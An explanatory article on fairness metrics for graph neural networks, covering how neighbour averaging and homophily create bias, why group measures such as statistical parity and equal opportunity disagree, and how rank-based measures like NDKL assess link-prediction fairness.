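# Fairness metrics for graph learning: why they disagree and what a shared benchmark can settle

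## Graphs, graph neural networks and how unfairness enters

Graph learning uses machine learning to make predictions from networks, such as people and their friendships or bank accounts and the payments between them. Some of these predictions help decide who gets a loan or sees a job advertisement. Researchers have therefore proposed many fairness metrics, which are formulas that use a model's predictions to calculate how unequally it treats people. These metrics often lead to different conclusions about the same model, partly because of the data.

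A graph consists of nodes and the edges, or links, that join pairs of them. In a lender's graph, for example, the nodes might be clients, with edges joining those who send each other money. Each node has features, the facts on file about that client, such as income and past repayments. It also has a label, here whether the client will repay. The lender knows the labels of old clients and has to predict those of new ones. The sensitive attribute is a property, such as gender, race, age or region, on which the decision should not unfairly depend. It may or may not be among the features. *Fairness Amidst Non-IID Graph Data* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2022) describes credit scoring from social-network data as a growing practice that has produced discriminatory decisions.

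Predicting each client's label is node classification. Link prediction scores pairs of nodes by how likely they are to be connected, as when a social network suggests friends. *Fairness-Aware Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the tasks by their inputs, which are one node's representation for a node task and two nodes' representations for a link task. A representation, or embedding, is the list of numbers a model computes for a node before making the final prediction. The two nodes in a pair can belong to different groups, so link prediction needs its own fairness measures.

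Papers on fair graph learning often report two measures of predictive performance, accuracy and AUC. Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the true label, usually with a predicted probability of 0.5 as the cut-off for a positive prediction. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive node gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It needs no cut-off, and random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

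### One round of averaging

A multilayer perceptron (MLP), the plainest kind of neural network, predicts a client's label from that client's features and ignores the links. A graph neural network (GNN) combines those features with the neighbours' features. The usual baseline is the graph convolutional network (GCN), whose core is an average. Hevapathige, Wijesinghe and Zehmakan (2025), in *Beyond Fixed Depth*, write one round of it as

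$$h_v = \frac{1}{d_v+1}\Big(x_v + \sum_{u \in N(v)} x_u\Big)$$

where $x_v$ holds the features of node $v$, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours and $d_v$ is their number. The network multiplies the result by weights that it learns in training and applies a nonlinear function. A second layer repeats the procedure on the output of the first, and so brings in the neighbours of neighbours. (The standard GCN also gives less weight to neighbours who have many links themselves; the plain average is easier to follow.) Without the averaging step, a GCN is an MLP.

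Now suppose the lender has sixteen clients, eight in group A and eight in group B. In each group, four will repay and four will default. The only feature is a credit score, which is 8 for every client who will repay and 2 for every client who will default, so both groups have the same scores, with a mean of 5. Every client has four links, all within their own group. The groups differ only in how many of each client's links lead to clients with the same label, which is three in A and one in B.

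| Client | Own score | Neighbours' scores | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, will repay | 8 | 8, 8, 8, 2 | 6.8 |
| A, will default | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 8 | 3.2 |
| B, will repay | 8 | 8, 2, 2, 2 | 4.4 |
| B, will default | 2 | 2, 8, 8, 8 | 5.6 |

Suppose the lender approves everyone with a score of 6 or more. On the raw scores, all eight good clients get loans. On the averaged scores, the four good clients in A get loans and nobody in B does. If the lender lowers the cut-off to 5, half of each group is approved, but the clients approved in B are the ones who default. No single cut-off sorts both groups correctly, because averaging has put B's defaulters above its repayers.

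Hevapathige and colleagues measure this with the signal preservation factor, which is one plus the number of same-label neighbours minus the number of opposite-label neighbours, all divided by $d_v+1$. The factor is 0.6 for A and −0.2 for B, so the original distance of 6 points between repayers and defaulters becomes 3.6 in A and −1.2 in B. *Cost-Sensitive Neighborhood Aggregation for Heterophilous Graphs* (2026) gives the counterpart for large random graphs. If two nodes of the same class link with probability $p$ and two nodes of different classes with probability $q$, averaging multiplies the class signal by $(p-q)/(p+q)$, so the sign flips when $q$ exceeds $p$.

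Averaging is still useful because real scores are noisy, and the mean of five noisy scores has a fifth of the variance of one. Hevapathige and colleagues measure how easy a node is to classify by the squared distance between the classes divided by the noise variance. One round of averaging multiplies that ratio by $d_v+1$ times the square of the preservation factor, which is 1.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Under their simplifying assumptions, a second round squares both numbers, to 3.24 and 0.04. The same layer therefore improves predictions for A and worsens them for B. A model trained on B alone could learn that a low average means a good client, but here one set of weights has to serve both groups.

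### Homophily

Homophily is the tendency of linked nodes to share a property, and heterophily is the opposite. *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness* (Loveland and Koutra, 2024) distinguishes the global homophily ratio, which is the share of all edges that join nodes with the same label, from the local ratio, which is the same share among one node's edges. In the example, local homophily is 0.75 for every client in A and 0.25 for every client in B. The global ratio is 0.5, which doesn't match the local ratio of any client.

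The share of edges that join people with the same sensitive attribute is a separate quantity, which *FMP* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2022) calls sensitive homophily. In the example it is 1, since no link crosses between the groups, and it can be nearly as high in real networks. *Say No to the Discrimination* (Dai and Wang, 2020) counted 882,765 links in a sample of the Slovak social network Pokec, and 842,961 of them, about 95%, joined users from the same region. Group size explains some of this. One region had 1.84 times as many users as the other, so links made without regard to region would stay inside a region about 54% of the time. The important quantity is the excess over chance, and the assortativity coefficient, which Chen and colleagues list beside the plain ratio, corrects for chance.

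Nodes like those in B may fare badly because their neighbourhoods are mixed, or because such neighbourhoods are rare in the training data. Ness, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) tested these explanations in *Disentangling Homophily and Rarity* by comparing six GNNs and an MLP on five datasets. Nodes with same-label neighbours tended to be easier to classify even where such nodes were rare, which counts against rarity as the main explanation. On the two homophilic datasets, the MLP beat every GNN on the nodes with the fewest same-label neighbours.

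Averaging had not always destroyed the information, however. Ness and colleagues retrained only the layers after the graph-dependent part of each model, and compared the gain on the rare nodes with the gain from retraining the whole model. In 13 of the 17 combinations of model and dataset with statistically significant results, partial retraining recovered more than 70% of the full gain. So a good part of the damage comes from the decision rule rather than the representation.

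That study has no sensitive attribute, but Loveland and Koutra include one. They trained GNNs on nodes with one pattern of local homophily, tested them on nodes with another, and measured the difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions. Unfairness rose by up to 24% on real datasets, mainly where the test nodes were far from the training pattern and had mostly unlike neighbours in an otherwise homophilic graph.

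### Features, links and aggregation

Chen and colleagues say bias can enter through the features, the links, and the aggregation that combines them. Features can contain familiar proxies, such as a postcode that stands in for ethnicity, and an MLP that uses one will be unfair even without a graph. Links add a second kind of proxy, because a client's contacts may reveal a group that the client's own file leaves out. Aggregation then carries information from the neighbours' files into the client's representation.

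Dai and Wang ran an early comparison that partly separates these. The task on the Pokec sample was to predict a user's field of work, with region as the sensitive attribute. They also trained an MLP with extra features describing each node's position in the graph, which gives the model link information without averaging neighbours' features.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUC (%) | Gap in positive predictions (points) |
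|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 65.3 | 71.3 | 3.8 |
| MLP with position features | 68.6 | 74.8 | 6.9 |
| GCN | 70.2 | 77.2 | 9.9 |

About half of the increase in the gap appeared when only the link information was added. The ordering was different on a much smaller network of 403 basketball players, where the MLP with position features had a larger gap than the GCN, 10.9 points against 7.9. Each figure is a mean of five runs, with a spread of one to two points.

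Deleting the sensitive attribute gives less protection in a graph than in a table, because a GCN's representations can still reveal it. *BeMap* (Lin, Kang and colleagues, 2023) trained an MLP and a GCN on Pokec data with the attribute removed from the inputs, then froze the first layer of each and trained a simple classifier to guess the attribute from that layer's output. The classifier put everybody in the majority group when it used the MLP's output, but when it used the GCN's, it did far better on minority users whose neighbours were also in the minority.

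Averaging over friends can increase or reduce bias. Jiang and colleagues show that it has two opposite effects on groups whose features differ. It pulls the group means together, which makes membership harder to infer, and it shrinks the spread inside each group, which makes membership easier to infer. Which effect is stronger depends on sensitive homophily. Their condition for an increase in bias uses the same arithmetic as the lending example, with groups in place of labels. For a node with four neighbours, averaging multiplies the separation between groups by 1.8 if three neighbours are from the node's own group, and by 0.2 if two are from each group. Large and dense graphs meet the condition more easily because each average includes more neighbours. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks*, cite some work in which links amplify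 bias and other work in which links reduce it, and call reconciling the two an open problem.

### When one person's prediction depends on another's data

Most fairness measures come from work on independent records, where each row of a table describes one person and the prediction for that person uses only that row. In the lending example, the prediction also depends on the client's neighbours. A good client in A has an averaged score of 6.8. If one of the three neighbours with a score of 8 drops to 2, the client's average falls to 5.6, below the cut-off of 6, and the lender refuses the loan although nothing in the client's own file has changed.

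*Fairness in Graph Mining* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates a related difficulty with two drawings of the same population, the second with more of the links inside the groups. A measure that uses only features, labels and group membership gives the same result for both, yet a GNN can turn evenly distributed features into biased representations on the second. Once the harm reaches the predictions, it appears as a gap in approval rates, but the gap doesn't show whether the features or the links caused it.

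Other measures require further decisions before they can be applied to a graph. One requires similar predictions for similar people, but similarity could mean similar files, similar positions in the network or both, and Zhang and colleagues note that nobody has settled this. Another requires a prediction to stay the same when the client's sensitive attribute is changed, so someone has to decide whether the client's links would have changed too.

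### From borrowed measures to competing families

Work on GNN fairness began with metrics borrowed from research on tabular data. Dai and Wang applied two group measures unchanged to GNN predictions, statistical parity (equal rates of positive predictions) and equal opportunity (equal rates among people whose true label is positive). Zhang and colleagues' review of the field divided fairness notions into group and individual fairness and found that most belonged to the first. The review did not classify causal ideas consistently, since it lists counterfactual learning among the group methods but also describes causal fairness as a special case of individual fairness.

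In 2022, Dong and colleagues divided fairness notions for graph learning into five families: group fairness, individual fairness, counterfactual fairness, degree-related fairness (equally good predictions for nodes with many links and with few) and notions for particular applications such as recommender systems. A year later, Chen and colleagues sorted the metrics by the object measured: the whole graph, a node's neighbourhood, the embeddings or the predictions. Their graph-level metrics include sensitive homophily, which one can compute before any model exists. Metrics that share a category in one scheme can fall into different categories in the other. More recently, *Fairness in Augmented Graph Learning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) listed structural fairness, its term for fairness between well and poorly connected nodes, alongside group and individual fairness.

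These families measure different things. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey of the wider field, warns that group and individual fairness can conflict with each other, and that either can conflict with accuracy. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) gives a small example from one hundred simulations. One of its graph models greatly reduced individual bias compared with logistic regression, a standard method that doesn't use a graph, with a loss of about 3% in accuracy. It did about as well as logistic regression on the group measures.

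## Group measures for node classification

Group measures compare a model's predictions for people who differ in a sensitive attribute. Suppose a lender tests a GNN on 200 former clients, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. The lender knows who repaid and wants to see whom the GNN would have approved.

| Group | Repaid, approved | Repaid, refused | Defaulted, approved | Defaulted, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
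| A | 48 | 12 | 12 | 28 |
| B | 28 | 12 | 6 | 54 |

Write $Y=1$ for a client who repaid, $\hat{Y}=1$ for a client the GNN approves, and $S$ for the client's group. The statistical parity gap is the difference between the two approval rates:

$$\Delta_{SP} = |P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=A) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=B)|$$

The GNN approves 60% of A and 34% of B, so ΔSP is 26 percentage points. The equal opportunity gap is the same difference among clients who repaid:

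$$\Delta_{EO} = |P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, S=A) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, S=B)|$$

These rates are 48 out of 60 and 28 out of 40, or 80% and 70%, which makes ΔEO 10 points.

Equalized odds is a stricter condition, under which the approval rates must match among the clients who defaulted as well:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, S=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, S=B) \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

The approval rate among people who repaid is the true positive rate, and the rate among people who defaulted is the false positive rate. Here the false positive rates are 30% and 10%. Comparing the groups on both rates gives two gaps. A common way to reduce them to a single number, which Dong and colleagues describe in their 2022 survey, is to report the larger one, here 20 points.

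The utility gap is the largest difference in predictive performance between any two groups. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning*, use it alongside ΔSP and ΔEO. If $U_i$ is the model's performance on group $i$, then

$$\Delta_{Utility} = \max_{i,j} |U_i - U_j|$$

The choice of performance measure can decide which group looks worse off. The GNN classifies 76% of A and 82% of B correctly, an accuracy gap of 6 points in B's favour. But on F1, which combines the true positive rate with the share of approved clients who repay, A scores 80% and B about 76%.

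All these figures come from the eight counts in the table, and none of the formulas uses the graph's links. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equalized odds and equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They call them oblivious because the measures depend only on how labels, predictions and groups occur together. They also proved that no oblivious measure can distinguish two situations with the same joint statistics, even if the situations have different causes and differ in how fair they seem.

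### What each measure counts as fair

The moral claim behind ΔSP is that a benefit should reach every group at the same rate, whatever the labels are. GNN papers usually cite *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) for this claim, which is a little odd because Dwork and colleagues argue at length that parity isn't enough. They do grant that if parity holds exactly, learning that someone got a loan gives no information about that person's group, and a lender can't get around the condition by using a proxy such as a postcode.

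They object that parity constrains how many people in each group get the benefit, but not which people. A firm could interview many minority candidates but deliberately choose weak ones, then use the results to justify not hiring from that group again. An employer can also choose the wrong people without malice. In another of their examples, the most talented students go into engineering in one culture and into finance in the other, so an employer who recruits only from finance picks the wrong people from the first culture even though parity holds. Hardt and colleagues add that a model can make the same mistake simply because it had little training data on one group. Averaging over neighbours can have the same effect. In the sixteen-client example of the previous section, a cut-off of 5 gave a ΔSP of zero, although the clients approved in B were the defaulters.

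Hardt and colleagues also object that parity can rule out a perfect predictor. In the table above, 60 clients in A and 40 in B repaid, so a lender that predicted every outcome correctly would have a ΔSP of 20 points, even though its decisions are hard to fault if the labels are trustworthy.

*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a survey, recommends parity where flawed or biased measurement has distorted the label, or where a regulation sets a standard for outcomes. Equal opportunity is a poor choice when the label is distorted. It rests on the moral claim that people who repay their loans should have the same chance of getting one, so it depends on an accurate record of who repaid.

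Suppose the lender gave clients in A a grace period but recorded late payers in B as defaulters, and 20 of B's 60 recorded defaulters had only paid late. For a new model that reproduces these records perfectly, ΔEO, the equalized odds gap and ΔUtility are all zero, and only ΔSP, at 20 points, is above zero. Yet by the rules applied to A, 60 clients in B were good, and the model approves only 40 of them, so the real gap in approval rates among good clients is 33 points.

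ΔEO also excludes everyone with a negative label. In the first table, the GNN approves defaulters in A three times as often as defaulters in B. Whether this favours A is debatable, since clients may not benefit from a loan they can't repay. Equalized odds covers both kinds of error, so it suits decisions where a wrong approval matters as much as a wrong refusal, but it depends on the recorded labels as heavily as ΔEO does.

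ΔUtility is based on the idea that a model should work equally well for everyone. That seems right for something like a medical diagnosis, where the correct answer is itself the benefit. It is less convincing for loans, because accuracy counts refusing someone who would repay and approving someone who would default as equal mistakes. The GNN is more accurate for B, but B's good clients are still less likely to get a loan. A developer could also close the gap by making the model worse for the group it serves better.

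### Hard labels, scores and the cut-off

Two papers can use the same symbol for different measures. A GNN outputs a probability for each client, and one can compare either the groups' average probabilities or their approval rates after converting the probabilities into yes-or-no decisions. With a cut-off of 0.5, if every client in group A scores 0.51 and every client in group B scores 0.49, the averages differ by 2 points and the approval rates by 100 points. If the scores are instead 0.95 and 0.55, the averages differ by 40 points but the approval rates are equal.

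Training procedures tend to use average probabilities, because a tiny change in the network's weights usually leaves every hard label unchanged and so doesn't show which way to adjust the weights. Lu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks*, penalise the gap in average probabilities during training, then report the gap in hard labels. The same mismatch occurs in theoretical work. Kariotakis and Konar (2026), in *FairProp*, prove an upper limit on the "soft" parity gap, which compares average probabilities, but evaluate their node classifiers on the hard gap. The two gaps would coincide if the model drew each label at random according to its predicted probability, but in practice it picks the more likely class, so the proven limit doesn't apply to the reported gap. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues also do their theory on probabilities, and say that the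 jump at the cut-off makes results about final decisions difficult or impossible to derive.

The cut-off is usually 0.5, mostly by convention. The sixteen clients from the previous section show how much the results depend on it. Averaging gave A's repayers a score of 6.8 and its defaulters 3.2, and gave B's repayers 4.4 and its defaulters 5.6.

| Cut-off | Approved in A | Approved in B | ΔSP | ΔEO | Accuracy (%) |
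|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | nobody | nobody | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 6 | repayers | nobody | 50 | 100 | 75 |
| 5 | repayers | defaulters | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 4 | repayers | everybody | 50 | 0 | 75 |
| 3 | everybody | everybody | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The model is the same in every row, so the gap depends on the cut-off. Hardt and colleagues point out that this dependence disappears if the scores themselves satisfy equalized odds, because decisions at any cut-off then satisfy it too. Otherwise, a reported gap describes only one cut-off, and the gap falls to zero as the cut-off approaches either extreme.

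The table also has a ΔSP of 50 in two rows, although A is ahead at a cut-off of 6 and B is ahead at 4, because the absolute value removes the sign. *User Modeling and User Profiling* (2024), another survey, cites a criticism by Purificato and De Luca that fairness analysis relies too much on absolute differences and on binary classification. An alternative is to use a ratio, as in the "80% rule" of the legal literature, which Hardt and colleagues discuss. Under this rule, one group's approval rate should be more than 80% of the other's. When approvals are rare, the difference can be small even though the ratio is far from equal. For example, rates of 2% and 1% differ by one percentage point, but one is half the other.

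### Which outcome is positive

Hardt and colleagues think of $Y=1$ as the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan or winning a promotion. If the lender instead codes default as positive, ΔSP stays at 26 points because the refusal rates differ by as much as the approval rates. ΔEO rises from 10 points to 20 because it now compares how often the GNN correctly flags defaulters, which is 70% in A and 90% in B.

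In Credit, a widely used graph dataset of 30,000 credit card clients, the positive label almost certainly means that the client paid, since 78% of the labels are positive and a card company could not survive long with a 78% default rate. This coding is easy to lose track of. Lu and colleagues describe the task as predicting default, and *FairGSE* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2025) says that a model that predicts positive for almost everyone classifies nearly all customers as defaulters.

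In other datasets, such as Pokec, where the labels are fields of work, neither outcome is an advantage. When a dataset has more than two classes, Lu and colleagues map the first two to 1 and the rest to 0, which they call common practice. One can compute ΔEO on such labels, but it no longer measures whether qualified people get what they deserve.

There is a formula that keeps all the classes. *Let's Grow an Unbiased Community* (2025) extends ΔSP by adding up the differences for every class $c$ and halving the sum:

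$$\Delta_{SP} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c} |P(\hat{Y}=c \mid S=A) - P(\hat{Y}=c \mid S=B)|$$

With two classes, the two terms are equal and the distance reduces to the ordinary gap. Dwork and colleagues used this distance in their original definition.

### More than two groups

Dong and colleagues' survey describes two ways to compare positive rates across several groups. One takes the largest difference between any two groups, as Kariotakis and Konar do, and the other takes the variance of the rates. The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose one model approves 60%, 60%, 40% and 40% of the clients in four regions, and another approves 62%, 50%, 50% and 38%. The first model is fairer by the largest difference (20 points against 24), but the second is fairer by the variance (72 against 100). For a continuous attribute such as age, the survey describes generalized demographic parity, which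 averages the distance between the mean prediction at each age and the overall mean. The usual alternative is to split age into two groups, but the result then depends on where the split falls.

People also belong to several groups at once. Suppose a lender approves 80% of older men, 20% of younger men, 20% of older women and 80% of younger women, with equally many clients in each group. The approval rate is then 50% for men, women, older clients and younger clients, so ΔSP is zero for both gender and age, even though the subgroups differ by up to 60 points. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) states that fairness across all combinations of attributes limits unfairness on each attribute, but the reverse isn't guaranteed.

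Dwork and colleagues warned that parity for a group doesn't guarantee parity for its subsets. An advertiser could show an advert to equal shares of two groups, but choose likely buyers in one and people with no interest in the other. According to *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026), Kearns and colleagues later extended statistical parity to such subgroups. In practice, subgroups can be too small to give reliable rates. Five yes-or-no attributes make 32 subgroups, which would average about 13 people each in the network of 403 basketball players.

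### Two meanings of EO

"EO" can mean equal opportunity or equalized odds. In the lender's first table, the gap would be 10 points under one reading and 20 under the other. Most GNN papers mean equal opportunity, including *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (Wo, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which labels the two standard gaps DP and EO. Some papers avoid the ambiguity with a longer abbreviation. *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (2025) uses ΔEop, and *Model-to-Data Distillation for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses EQOP. Readers comparing "EO" results across papers have to guess which metric is meant unless each paper gives its formula.

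### A model that approves everyone

If the lender approves all 200 clients, both groups have an approval rate of 100%, and so do the repayers and the defaulters within each group. ΔSP, ΔEO and the equalized odds gap are therefore all zero. They are also zero if the lender refuses everyone. Hardt and colleagues note that such constant predictors satisfy equalized odds trivially, and that the aim is to find a good predictor that satisfies it. ΔUtility, measured by accuracy, is 20 points here, but only because more of A's clients repaid. With equal repayment rates, it would also be zero.

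So the gaps mean little without a measure of performance. Here accuracy is enough to reveal the problem, since it falls from 79% to 50%, but it may not be enough when most labels are positive. On the Credit dataset, Ye and colleagues compared a vanilla GCN with several debiasing methods, including FairSIN, which uses information from neighbours in other groups to neutralise the sensitive attribute.

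| Measure on Credit (%, gaps in points) | Vanilla GCN | FairSIN |
|---|---|---|
| ΔSP | 14.6 | 0.5 |
| ΔEO | 12.3 | 0.4 |
| Accuracy | 75.7 | 77.9 |
| F1 | 84.0 | 87.6 |
| AUC | 74.1 | 72.0 |
| False positive rate | 46.0 | 99.8 |

FairSIN beats the GCN on the first four rows by predicting almost everyone positive. If 77.9% of the labels are positive, a model that always predicts 1 has an accuracy of 77.9% and an F1 of $2 \times 0.779 / 1.779$, or 87.6%. FairSIN's scores match these to one decimal place. AUC barely helps detect this problem because it ignores the cut-off. FairSIN's ranking is still reasonable, and a different cut-off might give a useful classifier.

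Combining accuracy and fairness into one number doesn't solve this problem either. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues use the distance to an ideal model with perfect accuracy and no parity gap, $\sqrt{(1-\text{accuracy})^2 + \Delta_{SP}^2}$, where lower is better. On the figures above, FairSIN scores better than the GCN, with 0.22 against 0.28. The problem is visible in the false positive rate, and would also be visible in balanced accuracy, the mean of the shares of positive and negative nodes that a model classifies correctly. Calculated from the published figures, balanced accuracy is about 50% for FairSIN, no better than predicting the same class for every node, and about 68% for the GCN.

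### What recent papers report

Dong and colleagues chose binary node classification for their 2024 benchmark because it matched most work in the field, and papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly use the same setting. *Grad2Fair* (2026), *FairGC* (2026) and *FairGU* (2026) all define parity and equal opportunity for a binary label and a binary sensitive attribute. Lu and colleagues do the same, and their only performance measure is accuracy. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) also assume binary labels and attributes in *Learning Fair Graph Representations with Multi-View Information Bottleneck*. *Let's Grow an Unbiased Community* allows many classes but only two groups.

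These papers are not a systematic sample, but *A Boolean Function-Theoretic Framework for Expressivity in GNNs* (2026) similarly reports that most methods in the wider literature assume a single known attribute and do not account for intersecting groups.

A few papers report more measures or allow more groups. *Comparing Methods for Bias Mitigation in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) adds false positive rates and accuracy because parity does not measure whether predictions are correct. Ye and colleagues report the overall false positive rate alongside accuracy, F1 and AUC. Kariotakis and Konar allow any number of groups but use parity as their only fairness criterion.

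Papers usually justify the standard pair of measures by precedent. The knowledge graph benchmark adopts ΔSP and ΔEop "according to prior studies", and Ye and colleagues assume binary attributes for simplicity, citing four earlier papers that did so. Following precedent has some merit, since readers need to compare a new method's results with earlier ones. But the results are comparable only if the papers also use the same cut-off, coding of the positive class and division into groups, and a table headed ΔSP and ΔEO does not specify any of these.

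## Measures for links and for poorly connected nodes

Besides the group measures above, a graph allows two comparisons that a table of separate records does not. One can compare a model's link predictions across kinds of node pairs, and its node classifications between nodes with many links and nodes with few.

### Dyadic fairness

Suppose a professional network uses a GNN to suggest new contacts. The model gives each unlinked pair of members a score between 0 and 1, and the site shows the pairs with the highest scores. Each pair involves two sensitive attributes, and researchers usually reduce them to one by asking whether they match. Two members of the same group form a same-group pair, and any other two form a cross-group pair. Dyadic fairness requires the model to score both kinds equally on average. Marey, Viard and Laclau (2026), in *k-hop Fairness*, write the gap as

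$$\Delta_{DP} = |E(\hat{Y} \mid S = S') - E(\hat{Y} \mid S \neq S')|$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the score and $S$ and $S'$ are the groups of the two members. (DP stands for demographic parity, another name for statistical parity.) The equal opportunity version is the same difference among pairs that really are linked.

Fairness measures for links are meant to counteract homophily, the tendency of people to connect within their own group. A model trained on a network with mostly same-group links will tend to suggest more of them, which matters because contacts affect people's careers. *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* (Mattos, Lina and Silva, 2025) cites an estimate that white women get 33% fewer job leads on average, because closed male networks pass on more of them.

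Equal average scores can still produce unequal suggestions, however. Suppose there are 500 same-group pairs and 500 cross-group pairs. The model scores half of the same-group pairs 0.9 and the other half 0.1, and it scores every cross-group pair 0.5. Both averages are 0.5, so ΔDP is zero. But the 250 highest-scoring pairs are all same-group, so if the site shows 250 suggestions, none of them connects the two groups.

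Whether the gap reveals this depends on how it is defined. Chen and colleagues define parity for a function that returns yes or no for each pair. If the 250 suggestions count as yes, the rates are 50% for within-group pairs and 0% for cross-group pairs, a gap of 50 points. *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues, 2026) uses the average scores within the top of the ranking. For the top 250, that version is undefined because there are no cross-group scores to average.

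### Merged pairs and ignored ranks

Mattos and colleagues find two faults in ΔDP. One is that it merges different kinds of pairs. With two groups, say men and women, a pair can be two men, two women or one of each. Suppose pairs of men score 0.8 on average, pairs of women 0.2 and mixed pairs 0.5, with as many pairs of men as of women. The same-group average is then 0.5, the same as the mixed average, so ΔDP is zero even though the model strongly favours links between men. Mattos and colleagues argue that, over many rounds of suggestions, such a skew can produce a glass ceiling that ΔDP does not detect. The problem grows with the number of groups, since ten groups make 55 kinds of pairs, which ΔDP still reduces to two.

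ΔDP's other fault is that it doesn't depend on rank. Even the yes-or-no version gives the same result for a list of ten suggestions whether its five cross-group pairs come first or last. Users focus mostly on the top of a list, so the order affects who gets new contacts.

### A measure that depends on rank

As a replacement, Mattos and colleagues adopt the normalized cumulative KL-divergence, or NDKL, which comes from research on fair rankings. It starts from a target $\pi$, the share of each kind of pair among the links of the existing graph. Next, one sorts the candidate pairs by score and, for every position $k$, works out the shares $\hat{\pi}_k$ of each kind among the top $k$ pairs. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence then compares those shares with the target:

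$$D_{KL}(\hat{\pi}_k \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_j \hat{\pi}_{k,j} \ln \frac{\hat{\pi}_{k,j}}{\pi_j}$$

It is zero if the shares match the target and grows as they move apart. NDKL is a weighted average of these divergences over all $K$ positions:

$$\text{NDKL} = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{\log_2(k+1)} \, D_{KL}(\hat{\pi}_k \,\|\, \pi)$$

where $Z$ is the sum of the weights. The weight is 1 at the first position, 1/2 at the third and 1/10 at the 1,023rd. The pair in first place also belongs to every longer list, so it influences all the terms.

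For the 1,000 pairs above, we can use just two kinds, same-group and cross-group, with a target of half each. Every list up to the top 250 contains only same-group pairs, so each divergence is $\ln 2$, and NDKL for the top 250 is 0.69. NDKL for the whole ranking is about 0.27, because the cross-group pairs come later. It would be about 0.006 if the two kinds alternated from the top.

NDKL values from different datasets are hard to compare because the upper limit varies. Mattos and colleagues prove that if the full ranking matches the target, NDKL can't exceed $\ln(1/\pi_{\min})$, where $\pi_{\min}$ is the share of the rarest kind of pair. That limit is 3.9 on their version of the Credit graph, where the rarest kind makes up 2% of links, and 1.7 on German, a graph of 1,000 credit applicants, where it makes up 19%. No ranking can reach zero, which they give as the lower limit, because the first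 place can only go to one kind of pair.

### What the original experiments found

Mattos and colleagues first isolated the effect of ranking order. They fixed the number of pairs of each kind at the values that minimise ΔDP, then arranged the pairs in the best and the worst order. Every pair was a true link, so both rankings were equally accurate. ΔDP was the same for both, while NDKL differed widely on all six datasets.

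They then compared nine existing methods with their own, MORAL. MORAL trains a separate model for each kind of pair, then fills each place in the ranking with a pair of whichever kind brings the running shares closest to the target. GraphAIR, a method that learns fair representations, had a ΔDP that rounded to 0.00 on five of the six datasets, but its NDKL for the top 1,000 pairs ranged from 0.07 to 0.67. MORAL had the lowest NDKL on every dataset, between 0.01 and 0.04. The two measures ranked GraphAIR and MORAL in opposite orders on NBA, the network of 403 basketball players, where GraphAIR had a ΔDP of 0 points and an NDKL of 0.09, and MORAL had a ΔDP of 7 points and an NDKL of 0.02.

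MORAL's low NDKL isn't much of an achievement in itself, because random scores would give the same value. The method chooses the kind of pair before it chooses the pair, so as long as it doesn't run out of any kind, its NDKL depends only on the target and the length of the list. Precision, the share of the top 1,000 pairs that are true links, is more informative. It was at least 0.95 on five datasets and 0.80 on NBA.

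### What the reproduction found

Oldenburg and colleagues tried to reproduce these results and concluded that all three main claims hold: ΔDP can hide unequal exposure, NDKL detects it, and MORAL reduces it with little loss of precision. They also found serious errors in the released code. It computed the target from node labels instead of kinds of pairs, and ΔDP from the group of only one node in each pair. MORAL's ranking step used raw counts where the paper specified shares. The code for NDKL and for splitting the data was missing.

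The corrected experiments covered three of the nine existing methods, and most of those scored far better than before. The figures for Facebook, a friendship network of 1,045 users, are typical.

| Method | NDKL, original | NDKL, rerun | Precision, original | Precision, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairAdj | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| FairWalk | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| DetConstSort | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
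| MORAL | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

DetConstSort reorders a ranking to meet group quotas. In the original results, it put no true links in its top 1,000. In the rerun, its precision equalled MORAL's on all six datasets because both methods reordered the output of the same models. MORAL still had the lowest NDKL, or tied for it, on every dataset, but it never led by more than 0.03.

GraphAIR was not among the three methods, so the most striking contrast in the original paper remains unchecked. If its ΔDP values came from the released code, they may not measure dyadic fairness.

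The claims about ΔDP and NDKL are better supported, since they follow from the formulas. An experiment can also show how often the measures diverge in practice. Oldenburg and colleagues compared the rankings before and after MORAL's reordering step on eight datasets, two of them new. On NBA, NDKL fell from 0.021 to 0.006 while ΔDP rose from 0.1 to 1.7 points. On the other seven datasets, both measures fell.

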